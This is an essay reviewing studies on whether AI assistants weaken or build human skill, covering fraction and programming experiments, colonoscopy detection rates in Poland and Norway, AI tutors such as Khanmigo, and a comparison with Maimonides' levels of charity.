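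Liu and colleagues pointed out the problem and fixed it in their second experiment. Everyone first solved three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude, which removed 11.7% of one group and 12.9% of the other. They also gave the people without AI a side panel of worked examples and took it away before the final problems, so that both groups lost something from their screens. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 (*d* = 0.20) but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

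One remaining difference between the groups was that the instructions encouraged people without AI to use pen and paper and take their time, but gave the AI users no such advice. Someone who has already been working on paper may find it easier to keep going.

The third experiment used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college entrance test. The drop in solved problems and the rise in skipping were both larger. The result is less precise because the experiment had only 168 people, but it makes it less likely that the effect is limited to arithmetic.

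Skipped problems counted as wrong in the fraction tests, and in all three experiments the gap in skipping is about half the size of the gap in solving. A good part of the lower scores may therefore come from people who didn't try. An adult is also unlikely to forget fractions in ten minutes, and the people without AI had just practised on up to a dozen problems, seeing the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. A third group that did something unrelated for ten minutes would help distinguish lost skill from missed practice. If that group also solved 71%, the AI would have deprived people of some practice without weakening the skill they already had.

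Liu and colleagues also compared people by how they had used the assistant in the second experiment. Those who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who mainly asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Because participants chose which to ask for, the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group. The groups had done about equally well on three easy fraction problems at the start, but scores on those problems are a poor measure of patience or enjoyment of arithmetic.

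People who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that had no assistant. Ignoring an assistant can hardly make someone better at fractions, so these people were probably more able or more determined from the start. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of people who asked for hints.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

Doctors who have worked for decades provide a better test of deskilling. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients whose doctors have higher rates are better protected against cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen, but they replace only part of the doctor's work, because the doctor still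 steers the camera and decides what to remove.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

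A fall this large would matter to patients if the AI caused it, but a lot else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that a heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

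Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, of 8 and 12 percentage points. If those centres had been lucky in the first three months, their rates would have fallen with or without AI. The study did not include any centres that never adopted AI, which would have provided a check.

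The results on AI days are also hard to explain by deskilling alone. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was better than on AI-free days but no better than before the AI arrived. The rate could be lower on both kinds of day because the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. Alternatively, the doctors may have become less attentive and the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, and suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI because doctors in them performed below their usual standard whenever the AI was off.

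The study is therefore more a reason to investigate deskilling than proof of it. In letters exchanged after publication, Budzyń and two co-authors said that they had meant to generate hypotheses rather than reach definite conclusions. Other writers still cite the study because there is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning published that October, relies on the Polish figures for its evidence on doctors' unaided skill and treats them as a signal that still needs confirmation.

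### Taking the AI away again

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same loss. It is not among the nine studies that Sánchez appraised in detail. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one, so the different results do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

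The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, the rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate at the end was significantly different from its rate at the beginning.

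When their performance was measured, the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. That is plausible, but the experienced Norwegian doctors may have lost little skill in the first place. The AI did not raise their detection rate, and the researchers think some of them may have been reluctant to use it, which would have made them less likely to become dependent on it.

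The trial also can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of two. The fall in Poland was six points, with its own margin of error, so the two results are compatible with either a small amount of deskilling or none. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, unlike the Polish one.

The less experienced doctors' results are hard to interpret because their last phase came on average about 17 months after their first, and doctors early in their careers might improve over such a period without any AI. If so, some never-skilling could have occurred even though they ended where they began. The researchers found no clear effect of time on detection, but they had no group that worked without AI throughout. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

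One small study points in the other direction. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six endoscopists and reported better later results among those who had trained with AI. With only six people, one gifted trainee could account for the difference. Training with AI may still help, because a system that points out growths a beginner has missed gives the beginner more examples to learn from.

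### How help could weaken skill

Lost practice is the simplest and best-supported explanation. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Many of the extra errors, such as calling a function without telling the program to wait for it, came from misunderstanding how the Trio library works. Programmers had to understand the library to fix them. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors, as one would expect if people learn to find errors by making them.

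Some AI users typed out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer but did no better on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin suspect that mental effort matters more than time. If so, the analyst would gain little from retyping a finished formula and more from working out why the old one failed.

Liu and colleagues propose that AI also changes people's sense of how long work should take. After getting several answers in seconds, someone may find a two-minute calculation slow. They then ask the AI again, which makes unaided work feel even slower. This could explain why people skipped problems they could solve.

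The evidence for this is indirect because the researchers did not ask participants how long they expected the problems to take or how hard the problems felt. Skipping carried no penalty, and people who had just lost a useful tool without warning may have skipped problems out of annoyance. The rise in skipping was also too small to be statistically significant in the largest experiment. The idea deserves a direct test, for example by asking people to estimate how long a problem will take, both before and after they have used an assistant.

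Liu and colleagues also suggest that people give up sooner because AI leaves them with a less accurate idea of their own ability. The evidence for this is mixed. The Turkish students did misjudge themselves. Those who had used the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it. Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

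But overconfidence doesn't easily explain giving up, since people who overrate themselves should be more willing to try. It seems more likely to make them stop studying too early. Also, not all AI users misjudge what they have learned. The programmers with AI rated their learning lower than the others did, and they had in fact learned less. Some wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

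In colonoscopy, the most likely mechanism is a change in attention. Other researchers used eye tracking and found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to mark something may search less thoroughly when it is off. This habit could develop within three months, even in someone with decades of experience, and could also reverse.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describe the change more favourably as "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors with AI may spend less effort scanning each image and more exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Defenders of calculators make the same argument. The Polish study did not measure where the doctors' attention went, so it neither supports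 nor refutes the idea. Van de Sande and colleagues still want hospitals to schedule regular work without AI and to track results with and without it separately.

The remedy depends on why the skill is weak. A doctor whose attention has slipped may need only a reminder and some days without AI, but a programmer who never learned Trio has to start from the beginning and may not know what they missed.

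### Longer use, later tests and newer tools

Liu and colleagues worry that small effects could build up over months or years of daily use. They might, but people could also adapt, for instance by learning which questions help them understand an answer. A ten-minute experiment is too short to show which happens. A much better test would cover something like the analyst's two hundred requests over three years. An employer could run one by randomly assigning new staff to different versions of an assistant and testing them without it every few months.

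The tests also came too soon to measure lasting skill. The students, the programmers and the people solving fractions were all tested in the same session as the AI help. People lose much of what they can do right after practice within a month, so an early test may exaggerate the benefit of working alone. It may also understate that benefit if people remember longest what they struggled to learn. Liu and colleagues cite one trial, by André Barcaui, that found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

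Researchers also need to measure how quickly people recover. The loss hardly matters if the manager who has stopped writing formulas can get back to the old standard in an afternoon, but if it takes a year, the company will discover the loss when it needs the skill. The Norwegian trial, the only one of these studies with a long period after the AI was gone, is also the one that found no lasting loss.

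None of the trials compares AI with help from another person. A student who copies a friend's homework presumably learns little too, so some of the harm may come from having the task done, whoever does it. AI would then matter mainly because, unlike a friend, it is always available and students can ask it as often as they like.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the newest tools, agents that work unattended. The students, programmers and online volunteers all used chat windows, in which they had to write a question, read the reply and do something with it. Some programmers spent up to eleven minutes composing their questions, and Shen and Tamkin think this may have helped them learn. They expect agents to reduce learning more because they remove most of those steps. This prediction has not been tested, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. An analyst who pastes in a finished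 formula at least sees it, but may never learn that a workbook was broken if an agent repairs it overnight.

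## Whether the same systems can build skill

An assistant can avoid weakening a skill without improving it. The guided tutor in Bastani and colleagues' Turkish trial seems to have done this, since its students scored about the same on the exam as classmates who had practised without AI. To show that AI builds skill, researchers have to find that people who used it perform better unaided than people who had no AI help. Showing that AI beats a good human teacher is harder still, because the comparison group also learns a great deal. A headline that an AI tutor "works" could mean no harm, a gain over no help, or a gain over good teaching, and the evidence for each is different.

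### Customer service when the AI went down

The best-known evidence that AI assistants improve performance at work comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by text chat. Managers gradually gave many of them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could send, change or ignore. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled gained little, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

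The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, once because an engineer's test crashed the system, and the researchers used these outages to see how agents worked without it. During outages, agents finished chats roughly 15 to 25% faster than they had before they got the assistant. Agents who had had the assistant for only a month were not much faster than before when it failed, but those who had had it for three months were.

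The improvement came from agents who had followed many of the suggestions in their first month. Those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, even after they had had access for a long time. Experience alone should have made both groups faster. But the agents chose how far to follow the suggestions, so the ones who followed them may already have been keener to learn.

The figures are also rough. Chats were only 10 to 15% shorter with the assistant running, so the outage figures, taken literally, would mean that agents worked faster without it. More likely, the estimate is imprecise because outages were rare, or easier chats happened to come in during outages. The researchers also had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so a shorter chat was not necessarily a better one. The outages are decent evidence that a few months of AI help did not leave these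 agents worse off, but weaker evidence of how much they learned.

This assistant offered ready-made replies, which is closer to substitution than to a lesson, and nobody had designed it to teach. The agents may have learned from it because they saw within moments how the customer reacted and could try the same approach in the next chat. Before the assistant arrived, managers had reviewed a few conversations with them in a brief weekly session, and often just told them to be quicker. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) contrasts these agents with a student who copies a whole solution and so skips the practice. Tsipursky calls this explanation a hypothesis because the studies did not test it directly.

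### An AI tutor against a good physics class

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared AI tutoring with a Harvard physics class in which students work on problems together and the instructor gives them feedback. Such a class is much harder to beat than brief weekly coaching, since earlier research had found that classes of this kind teach more than ordinary lectures.

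The 194 students each had two lessons, a week apart. Half studied surface tension at home with an AI tutor while the other half studied it in class. The next week they swapped and studied fluid flow. They took a short test before and after each lesson. The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI lesson, so the gain with AI was more than twice as large. The typical student also spent less time with the tutor, 49 minutes compared with about an hour of teaching in class.

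After adjusting for students' earlier physics results and other differences, Kestin and colleagues estimated the advantage at 0.63 standard deviations, which is between medium and large on the usual scale for Cohen's *d*. They think the true figure is higher, between 0.73 and 1.3, because some students scored close to full marks and the test could not measure what else they had learned.

Some of the AI tutor's advantage could come from who finished the lessons. If every student had completed both, the researchers would have had 194 final scores for each kind of lesson. They had 174 for the class but only 142 for the AI tutor. Students who did not do the lesson at home may have been less diligent, and leaving them out would make the tutor look more effective than it was. Adjusting for earlier marks reduces this problem but may not remove it.

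It is also hard to say how much of the gain was due to the AI. The researchers gave the tutor full worked solutions, so that it did not have to solve the physics itself, and built a platform that took students through each problem one part at a time. The lessons included recorded videos, and students could go at their own pace. A comparison group with the same videos and worked solutions but no chatbot would have shown what the conversation added.

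In the abstract of the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues no longer write that students learned "more than twice as much", only that they learned significantly more in less time. They recommend using such a tutor to introduce new material, so that the class can spend its time on harder problems and projects. They do not conclude that universities should replace their teachers.

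Individual human tutors are a stronger comparison for AI than a class, where one instructor has to serve many students. A few trials have made this comparison. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three of them, with 281 medical students in total. In one, students with an AI tutor did about as well as students with a human expert. In another, the AI-tutored students did better, but that trial had only 23 or 24 students in each group.

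In five British secondary schools, an online platform randomly assigned students who had misunderstood something to either a human tutor or AI-drafted messages. The students with AI-drafted messages did at least as well. However, an expert checked every message before it was sent, so the trial is better evidence of how AI can help tutors than of how well it can tutor alone.

There is therefore some evidence that AI can match or beat good human teaching, but it is limited to short periods and to tutors built for the purpose. An ordinary assistant answering a question about surface tension has no lesson plan or worked solutions from a professor.

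### Two years with Khanmigo

In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low tested an AI tutor for much longer and on struggling students. Their trial covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, a website of mathematics lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Khanmigo asks questions and gives hints but withholds answers. Students used the website and tutor in the schools' existing daily remedial sessions, which lasted 25 to 40 minutes. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the schools already included practice software without an AI tutor.

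Each term, the students assigned to Khanmigo gained about 1.3 more national percentile ranks than the others on the district's mathematics test. Over a school year this is between 0.06 and 0.08 standard deviations, well below what researchers usually call a small effect. Nearly all of the extra gain came in the second year, when students practised more, though the difference between the years could be due to chance. At about $15 per student per year, Khanmigo may still be good value.

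Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, prefers a larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. This estimate is for students who took part for the whole second year, whereas the lower figures also include students who had left the remedial sessions because their marks had improved. It is reasonable to want such an estimate, but to produce it Oreopoulos and Low had to assume that students stopped benefiting once they left. If those students kept some of what they had learned, 0.14 is too high.

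The trial shows a gain over ordinary remedial teaching, but it does not show that the AI caused the gain. For each hour of practice, students learned about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without Khanmigo. They also seldom used Khanmigo, so the exercises alone could explain the improvement.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment in the same district, which separates the effect of the AI from that of the exercises. More than 6,000 middle-school students used a practice program, and the researchers randomly gave some of them AI support within it. The researchers also varied whether students had to master one exercise before moving on. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right.

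A week later, everyone took another test. The most encouraging results came from students who had both the AI and the mastery rule, mainly on the first exercise they had practised. These gains were only marginally significant, so they may well be due to chance. Still, a comparison like this could show AI building skill, because both groups had the same software and the researchers waited a week before testing them.

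The Tennessee results are smaller than those from an earlier trial in Ghana, which Oreopoulos and Low cite. In that trial, two school sessions a week with Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, raised students' growth scores by about 0.36 standard deviations.

### When asking for help costs something

If people learn less because help is too easy to get, making it slightly harder to get might protect their skill. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested this with 124 American graduates in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. In each puzzle, participants had to put six objects in the only order that satisfied five rules. They first worked alone, then spent twenty minutes on puzzles with or without AI available, then worked alone again.

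Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents in the second phase. The AI was simulated and never made mistakes. Each request to it revealed the position of one object and cost some participants 0.1 points (about 1.5 cents) and others 0.18 points (about 2.7 cents). Participants averaged 6.7 requests at the lower price and 3.3 at the higher price. With so few participants, a gap of that size could still be due to chance.

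The researchers measured skill by the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last phases, this rose by 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 for people with more expensive help and 1.32 for people with cheaper help. We would expect this order if easy help hinders learning, but the evidence for it is again weak. At the end, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had had cheaper help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had AI.

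At the end, participants who had asked for help at least once placed 3.42 objects a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. People who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask, so this gap may not reflect the effect of asking. After allowing for ability at the start, Wu and colleagues found that people who spent more of their time reasoning alone before asking improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. Here too the participants decided for themselves when to ask, so the extra thinking may not have caused the improvement.

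The help in this experiment was also poor teaching. It showed people where an object went but not why, so it could finish a puzzle for them without teaching them to solve the next one.

### Telling people how they are using the AI

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people used an AI assistant's help without taking any of it away. They gave 704 British adults ten fraction problems to practise on and then six to solve alone. The assistant normally offered guidance on how to approach a problem, but gave the full answer to anyone who asked.

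After each practice problem, some participants received a short message about how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding on the next problem. The message did not tell them to ask for less. Other participants earned points for effort. A correct answer earned them 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, but only 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Another group received both the messages and the points.

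| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Final problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with messages | 13% | 67% |
| AI with effort points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The messages cut the odds that someone would ask for a full answer by about half. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) They also raised the odds of solving a final problem by an estimated half, though the margin of error just includes no effect. People were about as likely to ask for at least one full answer with or without the messages, but those who got messages were less likely to take two in a row. After taking one answer, people took the next one too 70% of the time without messages and 56% of the time with them.

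But the people who received messages did about as well as people who had never had AI, so the result is closer to avoiding harm than to improving on having no AI. It is also doubtful that AI alone did harm, because the difference between the people who had only AI and the people without it was small enough to be chance.

The points did not work. People who could earn them sought help of any kind on about a quarter fewer problems, even though guidance did not reduce their points, and they did no better afterwards. Making people give up points for answers can evidently discourage them from asking for hints as well.

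Maier and colleagues suspect that the assistant's default behavior also protected people. Fewer than 40% of those with AI alone ever asked for a full answer, whereas most AI users in one of Liu and colleagues' experiments said they used it mainly for answers. Having to ask may be enough to make some people try the problem first. It also leaves the decision to the user, who can still get the answer by asking.

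### How a skill-building exchange works

These studies suggest how an assistant could leave someone more able. Suppose the analyst now needs each product's share of total sales, and the total is in cell C51. She writes =C2/C51, which works, and copies it down the column. The formula in row 3 becomes =C3/C52, which gives an error because C52 is empty.

1. First attempt: the assistant asks her what she has tried and where she thinks the fault lies. The authors of *Process-Constituted Intelligence* argue that people develop an ability by attempting, failing and revising, so an assistant that makes the attempt for her takes away the part she would learn from. Her guess also shows the assistant what she has misunderstood. The Harvard physics tutor had a similar instruction, according to the public broadcaster KQED, to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.
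2. Hint: the assistant gives her just enough to carry on, for example by suggesting that she check which cell row 3 divides by. She finds that it is empty.
3. Explanation: the assistant explains that the reference to the total moved, just as the price table's did earlier, and that writing C$51 fixes it. The explanation is more useful now than it would have been at the start, because it answers a question she already has. It can still give her a false sense of understanding, so the assistant might ask her to predict what row 4 will contain. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study who asked for explanations with their code also did better than those who just took the code.
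4. Withdrawal: as in the loan form of help, the assistant gives fewer hints as she improves, and it waits for her to ask for them.
5. Test without help: a week later, she has to convert a column of prices into euros, with the exchange rate in cell H1. If she writes =D2*H1 and copies it down, every price after the first will come out as zero. If she fixes the reference without being told, she has learned something she can use elsewhere.

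None of these trials compared the whole sequence with a version missing one step, so the case for the sequence rests partly on theories of learning. The evidence for trying first is only suggestive, and the benefit of an explanation probably depends on what the learner does with it.

The last two steps are the easiest to leave out. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, that a human expert's support fades as the learner becomes more independent, while AI can become a permanent part of how the person works. They think a doctor's training needs both kinds of support. Permanent support may be fine for a doctor who will always have the AI, but then nobody finds out what the doctor can do without it.

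A test matters because people are poor judges of their own progress. Maier and colleagues' messages changed what participants asked for, but did not make them noticeably better at predicting their scores. The customer-support agents were tested only because their system broke down. An assistant could deliberately offer the analyst a test on a day when a wrong formula would do no damage.

### Whether people use learning modes

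OpenAI (ChatGPT Study Mode), Google (Gemini Guided Learning) and Anthropic (Claude Learning Mode) each offer a version of their assistant meant for learning. Maier and colleagues describe all three as emphasising guiding questions and the learner's own reasoning. A person who wants to learn no longer has to write a long prompt asking for hints. But these modes can only help if people turn them on and keep using them when the work becomes difficult.

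People can try such a mode and still use it rarely. Khanmigo takes the same approach, and in the second year of the Tennessee trial, 96% of the students whose records Oreopoulos and Low examined sent it at least one message. But the typical student used it on only a third of the days they practised and, after making a mistake, when a tutor ought to be most useful, turned to it in 17% of exercise sessions.

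Oreopoulos and Low also sorted the messages that students sent during exercises.

| What the student sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

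Khanmigo asks questions, so a student who gives a short answer like "48" may have worked it out carefully. But few students asked questions of their own. One told the tutor to give the answer because the exercise was already marked wrong and there was no point in redoing it.

For most of the trial, students had to click to open the tutor, Khanmigo. In January 2026, Khan Academy made it open automatically soon after the page loaded, but the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned the site so that Khanmigo joins in during practice without being asked.

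Students have also made little use of at least one other AI tutoring program besides Khanmigo. LA School Report, an education news site, describes a study in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions.

Adults who choose a learning mode may behave differently. They have decided to learn, whereas the Tennessee students were in remedial mathematics because of their test scores. The Harvard students, who had a lesson to complete for their course, typically spent 49 minutes with their tutor. But people in a learning mode can switch to getting answers, which Khanmigo's users could not do. To show whether the modes build skill, the companies would need to report how often people leave them halfway through a problem, and how well those who stay do later without help.

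Khan told the education news site Chalkbeat that the Tennessee results highlighted "how much motivation matters". Schools can supply some of that motivation through structure. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in India in which schools set aside time each week for Khan Academy, supervised the students and monitored their progress. Practice rose from 7 minutes a week to 47, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks. The analyst has no teacher to protect her practice time, but her employer could set aside half an hour a week for it. That would probably help her more than another button in the assistant's menu.

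## Whether relying on a machine is the dependence Maimonides meant

Suppose the analyst never gets that half-hour of practice and asks an assistant for her formulas until she retires. Maimonides wanted first-level aid to keep a person from coming to "need people" (*yitztarekh la-briyot*). *Briyot* literally means "creatures", but in rabbinic Hebrew it is an ordinary word for other human beings. On the plain wording, then, an analyst who needs only a machine does not need people and has already reached the first level.

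That conclusion is hasty, because Maimonides wasn't thinking of such machines and so neither included nor excluded them. He also didn't object to every kind of need. A man who buys bread needs the baker, but he isn't a beggar, because he pays. The analyst's employer pays for her assistant, so she resembles the baker's customer. People who use a free assistant are harder to place. Like beggars, they get something for nothing, but they get it from a company that hopes to earn money from them in some other way.

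In Maimonides' Cairo, a person who needed charity had to ask in front of others and relied on money that other people also needed. The help could stop, and its quality depended on whoever managed the fund. Relying on a machine may have only some of these drawbacks.

### Asking a machine instead of a person

Shame seems to carry over least to relying on a machine. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a survey of 5,660 American adults in late 2025. Among those who had asked an AI about their health in the past month, 18% said one reason was that they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 18% of all American adults ever use a chatbot for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. That is about half of those who use one for any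 of the health reasons in the survey. People may admit to discomfort more readily than to embarrassment.

Speed matters more than shame in both surveys. In West Health's, 71% wanted answers quickly and 42% wanted help outside business hours.

Shame may play a larger part in therapy. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 395 users of Ash, a chatbot made for emotional support. The 74 people who mentioned shame or stigma as a barrier to therapy rated Ash about 0.45 points more helpful on a five-point scale. But this difference appeared only among people who had already had therapy.

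The wording of the questions may explain this. The researchers asked people who had never been to therapy why they hadn't gone, but invited the others to comment on the professionals they had seen. Someone who responded that they had felt judged by a therapist would naturally prefer a chatbot. Two of the four researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Zhao's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* describes a survey of more than 400 people in the first six months of a job. Those who most wanted to avoid looking incompetent were more likely to ask AI, which Zhao calls a "safe and secret" way to get help. People who wanted to stand out as competent tended to ask colleagues, because a good question can make a newcomer look keen.

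In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 computer science students two tutoring sessions by text and told them that one tutor was human and the other was AI. The same person wrote both sets of replies, so any difference in shame should come from what the students believed about the tutor. With the "human" tutor, some students felt pressure to avoid mistakes or not to ask too many questions, while others felt a connection and worked harder. The study was small, and the differences in questionnaire scores could be due to chance. Still, some students were less anxious because they believed nobody was there. That belief was false, as was the one Maimonides relied on when he let givers call their charity a loan.

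However, most students don't prefer the machine. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), 42% of 330 students preferred a human tutor, fewer than 4% preferred an AI tutor alone, and the rest would accept either. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) reports that 25 students on a cybersecurity course praised their AI tutor for being available, but only 8 praised it for lower social barriers. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reports that just under a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds would ask a chatbot about schoolwork before a trusted adult.

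Some students now worry that someone will catch them using AI. One student in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), a set of 17 interviews, described classmates who used it at home but were scared to use it in class. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a student felt ashamed when a sister noticed their AI use and disapproved. This kind of shame did not appear to help students control their use.

### Anonymity and the provider's records

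Maimonides' second, third and fourth levels protect the poor person by hiding the identity of the giver, the recipient or both. At the fourth level, the recipient knows the giver but the giver doesn't know the recipient, as when the poor took coins from a sheet slung over a sage's shoulder. An AI assistant that people can use without an account is closest to this level, because users know which company is helping them but the company need not know who they are.

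A user who signs in gives the company a name or an email address, and often a payment card, and the company may keep the conversation. Strictly speaking, the giver and recipient then know each other, as they do at the lower levels of Maimonides' ranking, even if no employee ever looks at this information.

A company can have a good reason to keep records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company keeps customers' data from Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. But the records may contain things that users would tell nobody else. KFF, an American health research organisation, found in early 2026 that 41% of people who use AI for health information had uploaded personal medical information such as test results, and that 65% of those who had done so were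 worried about its privacy. The sage with the coins could not have told anyone who had taken them, but a court could order a company to reveal who had used its assistant, and a thief could publish the records.

Asking an AI in private can also make it harder to ask a person next time. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave 248 American office workers descriptions of work situations and asked whether they would want a colleague's feedback. Their intention to seek feedback was on average 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale when the worker in the description had used AI. The largest drop, 0.41 points, was for brainstorming. Whether the AI had assisted with the work or done it all made no clear difference.

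The intention to ask for feedback was about 0.3 points lower when the worker's conversation with the AI was private than when colleagues could see it. Some participants explained that a visible conversation proved they had already tried and saved them from explaining the problem from scratch. One wrote that asking after private use "felt more vulnerable". The participants already used AI often and were responding to imaginary situations, so real workers may behave differently with a deadline approaching.

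Asking colleagues for help less often could be a loss, even if each request was slightly embarrassing. Zhao found that newcomers who asked colleagues formed stronger bonds with them, while asking AI did not have this effect. Colleagues also take turns helping each other, so a worker who asks for help is more like a partner than a recipient of alms. Maimonides probably did not mean this kind of mutual help when he told people to avoid needing others.

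Maimonides' preference for giving before the poor person asks may not carry over to AI either, because asking a machine for help is less humbling than asking a person. An unrequested offer can also imply that the user is struggling. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) examines how unrequested help from AI can threaten people's view of themselves and make them less willing to use it.

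An assistant can spare its user nearly all the embarrassment of asking and still fail at the first level, which is helping the recipient become self-sufficient. The analyst can request the same lookup formula every Monday without embarrassment, whereas a colleague's visible surprise might have persuaded her to learn it by the third week. The secret chamber in the Temple likewise spared the poor shame but did not by itself make them self-sufficient.

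### What one more request costs

One more AI answer costs little, as the price of Khanmigo suggests. When an AI gives the analyst a formula, nobody else has to go without one, whereas a loaf handed out from Cairo's communal fund was no longer available to others.

The low price is a large part of the appeal. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 22% of American adults used chatbots to get health information at little or no cost. West Health found that among recent users earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had asked an AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Teaching these people to manage without the assistant would save the community almost nothing, and many of them may still need a doctor.

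The aim of relieving the community therefore gives little reason to make people rely less on AI, and can even be a reason to use it. Some of Chow and colleagues' participants said they did not want to bother coworkers with questions that AI could answer. Maimonides told poor people to bear hardship rather than burden the public, but the analyst can avoid burdening her coworkers without hardship by asking AI.

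But some of the burden may still fall on them. Chow and colleagues mention "workslop", badly checked AI output that other people have to interpret or correct. If the analyst saves an hour but sends round a report with a wrong total, three colleagues may each spend an hour dealing with it. An agent that works all night also uses far more computing than a one-line answer, and a provider that runs short has to ration its customers' use.

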